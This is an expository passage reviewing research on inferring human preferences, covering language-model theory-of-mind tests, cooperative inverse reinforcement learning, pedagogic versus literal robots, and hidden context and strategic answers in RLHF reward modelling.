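People reveal their assumptions about each other whenever they write about what someone did and why. Armstrong argues in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* that models trained on human text have therefore absorbed these assumptions. He was answering an objection from Stuart Russell, who thought it ridiculous to suppose that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but said he had tried to lose to his young daughter and had sometimes failed because she missed the obvious move.

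He described a weak queen move by Kasparov to GPT-3, an early language model, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. When the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, the answer was that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's daughter, the answer was that he probably cared more about encouraging her. Both answers are sensible, but the second prompt already included the fact that Kasparov was trying to encourage her to play, so the model hardly needed to infer it. A reader who repeated the test found that an earlier version, which had no training on human feedback, gave mostly unhelpful answers. The useful assumptions may therefore have come partly from the people who rated the model's answers and from the company that instructed them.

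Armstrong also warned that a model may use a word such as "flourishing" correctly in text without the meaning people give it, or may apply it wrongly in new situations. Later researchers tested the more basic question of whether models can use such knowledge to infer what someone wants from a description of their behaviour.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) adapted Baker's food-truck experiment. Their character passes an open Chinese restaurant, finds the Japanese one closed and goes back to the Chinese one, although a Mexican one is also open. As with the trucks, only one ranking fits the walk, with Japanese first, Chinese second and Mexican third. The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of 20 possible sets of preferences, which it had helped to write, and asked how likely each was. It gave the right set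 a probability of only 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent each would get if all were equally likely. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 11.9 per cent.

Gelpí and colleagues then asked the model only how likely each move would be under each set of preferences, and combined its answers using Bayes' rule. The correct set now received a probability of 48.4 per cent. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the character still walked away from it, the same set received only 0.3 per cent. GPT-4o's estimates of how hungry people behave were evidently good enough, but it had combined them badly on its own. Its list of 20 sets of preferences also excluded every other explanation in advance, as the researcher's choice of hypotheses does in an ordinary Bayesian model.

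In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o applied its assumptions consistently. In one story, a character chooses between fruit in a nearby box and fruit in a basket 50 steps away. In the other, a visitor to a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each situation in one story has an exact logical counterpart in the other, so a general understanding of minds should give matching answers. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the stories, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about desires hardly matched, with a correlation of 0.18. Even within one story, the desires it inferred often didn't fit its own predictions of what the character would do.

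Muchovej and colleagues ran these tests in November 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Some failures from that period were also failures to keep track of events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) combined GPT-4o with a program that works through the described events and checks them. The check raised accuracy on three standard tests from 74–80 per cent to 80–89 per cent, close to human accuracy on two of them.

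Newer models find many of the goals that people find, but they also report goals that users don't have. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can infer what computer users intend from records of their on-screen activity. GPT-5.2 identified 84.5 per cent of the intentions, compared with 89.7 per cent for people. Models gave far more false alarms than people, whose reported intentions were real 98.8 per cent of the time. On an overall score that penalises such errors, people scored 90 and the best model scored 28. People took 15 to 20 times as long over each record, so some of the difference may come from care rather than better assumptions.

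Models can avoid favouring one goal over others when a task gives them little human context. In a test with toy blocks in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model rated all the possible final arrangements as equally likely after someone put down one block, because that move didn't distinguish between them.

Preferences that people never state are harder to infer, especially when the clues are scattered. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which models had to infer users' preferences from behaviour and choices spread through long records. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6 on the shorter records and 41.4 on the longer ones. A much smaller model with a memory method designed for the task scored 62.9 and 51.9. A good part of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding the right clues.

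Engineers already use such assumptions to choose between rewards. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup across a table and tells it to keep away from the laptop. The path also passes close to a plant, so a reward for being near plants would fit the demonstration too. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify the features of the scene that are relevant to the instruction, then trains the reward to ignore the others. This excludes the plant, which is nearly always right, but the demonstration itself contains no evidence that the plant is irrelevant.

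The assumptions a language model learns from its training data fit some people better than others. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that language models tend to explain success by effort or ability and failure by luck or difficulty, but to different degrees for different groups of people. The largest differences were between men and women. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) cites several studies in which models gave answers typical of Western countries even when asked about other cultures. Such a model might explain the unpaid loan as Miller's American participants would, wherever the borrower lived. Chen and colleagues used a language model to list what their characters could have done instead, and instructed it to answer as an ordinary adult from the United States. They warn that such instructions don't fully correct the Western bias, and that researchers studying another community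 would need to check the model against data from that community.

Later models will probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these tests, but even a model that learned perfectly how people interpret each other would make the errors people share. Given only the recipe and the purchase, it would assign a 98 per cent probability to Ben wanting anchovies, even if he had gone out to buy tuna for his lunch.

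## Learning from a person who cooperates with the observer

Ben could quickly correct this observer if he knew someone was trying to learn what he wanted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this, because it treats people as if they didn't know anyone was watching. People who know an observer is trying to help them have a reason to act differently, since they benefit if the observer understands them.

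### One reward and two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity $\theta$, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. Because they share the human's actual reward, both gain when the robot learns about $\theta$, which gives the human a reason to teach it. If the robot sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for them without acquiring a desire for coffee itself.

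Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best strategy if the human acts as though alone. But acting this way is often a poor way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects it. In an example from the paper, a human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

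Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that $\theta$ was somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those are worth only 1, but the robot infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In general, one of each is better than two staples when

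$$1+50>2(1-\theta)+90(1-\theta),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta>\tfrac{41}{92}\approx0.446.$$

By symmetry, one of each is better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below 0.554. A human acting alone would have a reason to make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

The informative action still doesn't identify $\theta$. A robot that understands this strategy can't tell whether $\theta$ is 0.45 or 0.55 when it sees one of each, or whether $\theta$ is 0.1 or 0.4 when it sees two staples. The human has taught the robot enough for its next decision and has no reason in this game to teach it more.

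Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid before the robot has to navigate by itself from a random starting point. An expert demonstration goes straight to the most rewarding area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstration also visits other rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the instructive demonstrations gave better results on all three of the researchers' measures.

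### Reading actions as messages

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place. The person adds the third and the robot adds the last. To build shape A, the person has to put the third block at the side. Shape B still needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

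A *literal* robot assumes that the person ignores what it will infer. On this assumption, someone who wants A always puts the block at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time. If the robot starts with a probability $b$ that the person wants A, then after seeing a block at the side it calculates

$$P(A\mid\text{side})=\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.2, this is only a third, so the robot completes B. A block on top would have ruled out A, so a person who wants A gets B whatever they do.

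A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person acts *pedagogically*, meaning that they choose actions partly for what these reveal. It expects someone who wants shape B to put the block on top, because only that action shows clearly that they want B. If the person puts the block at the side, the robot infers that they want A. This inference is reliable only if people who want B avoid the side position, since, apart from what it reveals, that position is optimal for either shape.

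Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, found the same effect in a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. When the human waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added it. With four possible recipes, a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal robot and a human who acted as though alone. These simulated humans behaved exactly as the robot assumed, with fairly little noise in their choices. When their choices were much noisier, the success rates fell to 29 and 24 per cent.

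### Showing and doing

Real people do act differently when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who chooses a path $j$ according to how strongly it would convince a literal observer of the true reward $r$:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j\mid r)\ \propto\ P_{\text{observing}}(r\mid j)^{\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a more careful teacher. In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned money for reaching the right goal. The other earned money according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching the goal already showed the partner where it was, but people who were teaching still tended to choose routes that pointed away from the other goals. They took the more informative route on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the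 task.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the participants knew which colours were safe. Teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours and revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for the other participants. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching, learned the rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the others'.

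Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used data from the second experiment to test whether a pragmatic robot would learn even more. As expected, it did worse than a literal robot when people were only doing the task. It also did slightly worse when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason was that the teaching model described only 70 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent but was still higher than the literal robot's, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

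A more accurate model of people's behaviour might not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict actions better but lead to worse inferences about rewards. This can happen when the model is more accurate mostly on actions that only one reward could explain, but predicts poorly the ambiguous actions on which the inference depends.

They also prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic human always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The blocks illustrate this. If 20 per cent of people want A and the robot knows it, the pairs build the right shape this often:

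| | Person acts as though alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds B, so it is right for the 80 per cent of people who want B. The pragmatic robot is always right when people act to teach it. But if people act as though they were alone, half of those who want B put the block at the side, and the pragmatic robot builds A for them.

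Lazarski and Fisac defend the pragmatic robot because it gives people more control. Someone who wanted B and got A can put the block on top next time, whereas someone who wants A can do nothing to make the literal robot build it. This is a good reason to prefer the pragmatic robot when people can see its mistakes and try again. That control doesn't help when the robot learns from a single recorded demonstration by someone who may not have been teaching.

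### Robots that explain themselves

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested communication in both directions. In its computer game, a human commander guides three robot scouts across a dangerous map. The scouts can save time, investigate possible bombs, explore or collect gold. The researchers told each commander how much each goal mattered, as a percentage. The scouts didn't know these percentages and started by assuming 25 per cent for each.

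In each round, every scout proposed a route and the commander accepted or rejected it. The scouts interpreted these answers both literally, assuming that commanders tend to accept routes that serve important goals, and pragmatically, assuming that commanders choose the answers that would most improve the scouts' estimates.

The 135 participants formed three equal groups. The first saw only the scouts' proposals, the second also saw a brief explanation, and the third also saw a full explanation of the scouts' reasons and current estimates. The scouts' ranking of the goals correlated with the true ranking at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in these three groups. If we ignore ties, the scouts put about 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs of goals in the right order. The differences between the groups appeared within the first quarter of the game.

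All the scouts used the same learning method, so the explanations must have worked by improving the commanders' answers. Commanders who saw no explanations also didn't get better at judging what the scouts had learned, which would have made it hard to know what to correct. The study doesn't show how much the pragmatic interpretation contributed, because no group played with purely literal scouts. The researchers assigned the values, so they could check the scouts' estimates exactly, but the commanders never had to work out or express their own preferences.

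### What answers to questions identify

An observer can also ask people directly. Usually, people choose the better of two options, and the observer assumes that they follow the softmax rule at a temperature of 1. Their choices then determine the differences in value between options, but not the values themselves. Anna, who values coffee at 4 and tea at 2, chooses coffee over tea 88 per cent of the time. So would someone who valued them at 1 and −1, but that person would usually choose nothing over tea. If the temperature is unknown, the comparisons don't determine the scale of the values either, as with other choices.

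*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparing two items is also meaningful only if other comparisons connect them. If people compare drinks only with drinks and cakes only with cakes, each group has its own unknown constant, and the answers can't show whether anyone prefers tea to a bun.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show how extra questions fix both the constant and the scale. In their model, judgements of an item follow a bell curve with a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, both of which can differ between items. Comparisons don't change if the observer adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. The observer therefore also asks whether each item is at least as good as a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the numbers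 of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds each threshold, which the observer can work out from the shares of people who say yes. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

For example, suppose no drink is worth 0 and a pastry is worth 4. If 97.7 per cent of answers rate coffee at least as good as no drink, and 50 per cent rate it at least as good as a pastry, then $z_1$ is 2 and $z_2$ is 0. The value of coffee therefore has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

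The thresholds supply the zero and the unit, so they have to mean the same thing in every answer. If two people both say that coffee is exactly as good as a pastry, coffee gets the same value for both, even if one loves pastries and the other hardly cares about them. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, other reward models or language models supplied the threshold answers. This improved performance on four datasets of human preferences, but the zero and unit came from those models.

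Sometimes neither option is better overall, for example when one route is faster and the other is safer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two options are incomparable, and treat this answer as evidence that the person's objectives conflict instead of discarding it. But when the observer has to infer several objectives at once, the answers leave more than an added constant undetermined.

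### Context that the model doesn't see

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses comparisons from many people. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. Hidden context includes who is answering, what instructions they received, and mistaken beliefs like those of the evaluators who misjudged the robot hand.

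Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students in the United States about college. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users would lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information and the other 20 per cent would gain 10. Including it is then worth 1.2 on average. If the low-income students would gain only 2, including it is worth −0.4 on average. In both cases 80 per cent of comparisons go against including it, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

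They also prove that the standard method ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave an example in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the same research. Options are numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone. Any other option is worth twice its number to half of the people and nothing to the rest, so its average value is also its number. An option at 0.99 therefore has a higher average value than one at 0.79, but the reward model ranks it lower because it wins only about 55 per cent of its comparisons, while the option at 0.79 wins about 89 per cent.

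Hidden context can lead a reward model to score harmful answers too highly. In one widely used dataset, some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model had no information about which criterion each person had used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. A model trained on both kinds of comparison gave the harmful answer the higher score 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. However, the second model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

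They then trained models to estimate a range of values for each response instead of a single number. In one version, judging responses by the low end of the range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32 to 13 per cent without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. A wide range can be a sign that something is missing from the data, but developers still have to find out what.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible explanations for anonymous answers that split 50–50. Everyone may be wavering, half the people may firmly prefer each option, or nobody may have a preference and people may be guessing because they have to answer. Asking the same people again separates firm disagreement from the other two, because people with firm preferences repeat their answers. Letting people abstain reveals those who have no preference. Asking twice assumes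 that people don't simply remember their first answer, because someone who repeats it to seem consistent would look like someone with a firm preference.

Richer answers can also reveal what kinds of people are in the group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons don't identify the mix of preferences among people, and that rankings of three or more options are needed. Suppose half of a café's customers rank coffee first, tea second and juice third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of drinks then splits the customers evenly. The same would happen if all six possible rankings were equally common, but complete rankings would distinguish the two cases.

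### Strategic answers and missing preferences

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human and the robot want the same thing, but when one system learns from many people, each person may gain by influencing the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three customers prefer coffee to tea and tea to juice, while two prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice. With two points for a first place and one for a second, coffee beats tea by 8 to 7. If the two tea drinkers pretend to like juice more than coffee, tea beats coffee by 7 to 6. An observer who believed their answers would be wrong about both their preferences and the group's.

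People may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers with no preference behind them. It argues that researchers should find out where an answer falls on this spectrum before combining it with others. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related objection to assistance games, another name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot in these games is uncertain which reward function the person has, but assumes that they have one. The original game also assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed and that the human knows it. A robot built on these assumptions would treat a person's hesitation as noise or as evidence about $\theta$, even if the person was still making up their mind. It also could not represent preferences that its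 own questions had changed.

### What a signal can separate

If people know what they want and answer honestly, they can resolve ambiguities that their ordinary behaviour leaves open. The hill-walker can say that they would refuse a lift to the park. The person at the barrier can say that they hadn't heard the road was closed, and someone who keeps putting off a walk can say that they meant to go. An observer who trusts these answers no longer needs to watch the person in a second environment or make an assumption about their beliefs.

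Demonstrations can't always do the same. On the open road, the original person and the hill-walker are equally likely to take any given path, so no path would make a literal observer favour either of them. In the model by Ho and colleagues, a teacher with either reward would therefore choose between paths at random, and a pragmatic observer would learn nothing either. This kind of teaching works only when the two rewards already lead to some difference in behaviour.

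A convention can help an observer infer what a person wants, but only if both share it. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but reversing them would work equally well if both sides expected it. If the person matches the colours and the robot interprets them as reversed, each press increases the probability the robot assigns to the wrong object.

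Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best pair of strategies for players who can coordinate perfectly beforehand, and they acknowledge that such coordination is unrealistic for people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers methods by which both sides can learn nearly optimal strategies through repeated interaction, but the human, like the assistant, must learn in a prescribed way.

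In practice, a person who gets the wrong object will usually complain, and the robot can then revise its interpretation. This still assumes that the person isn't complaining about getting what they wanted, as someone with a negated planner would.
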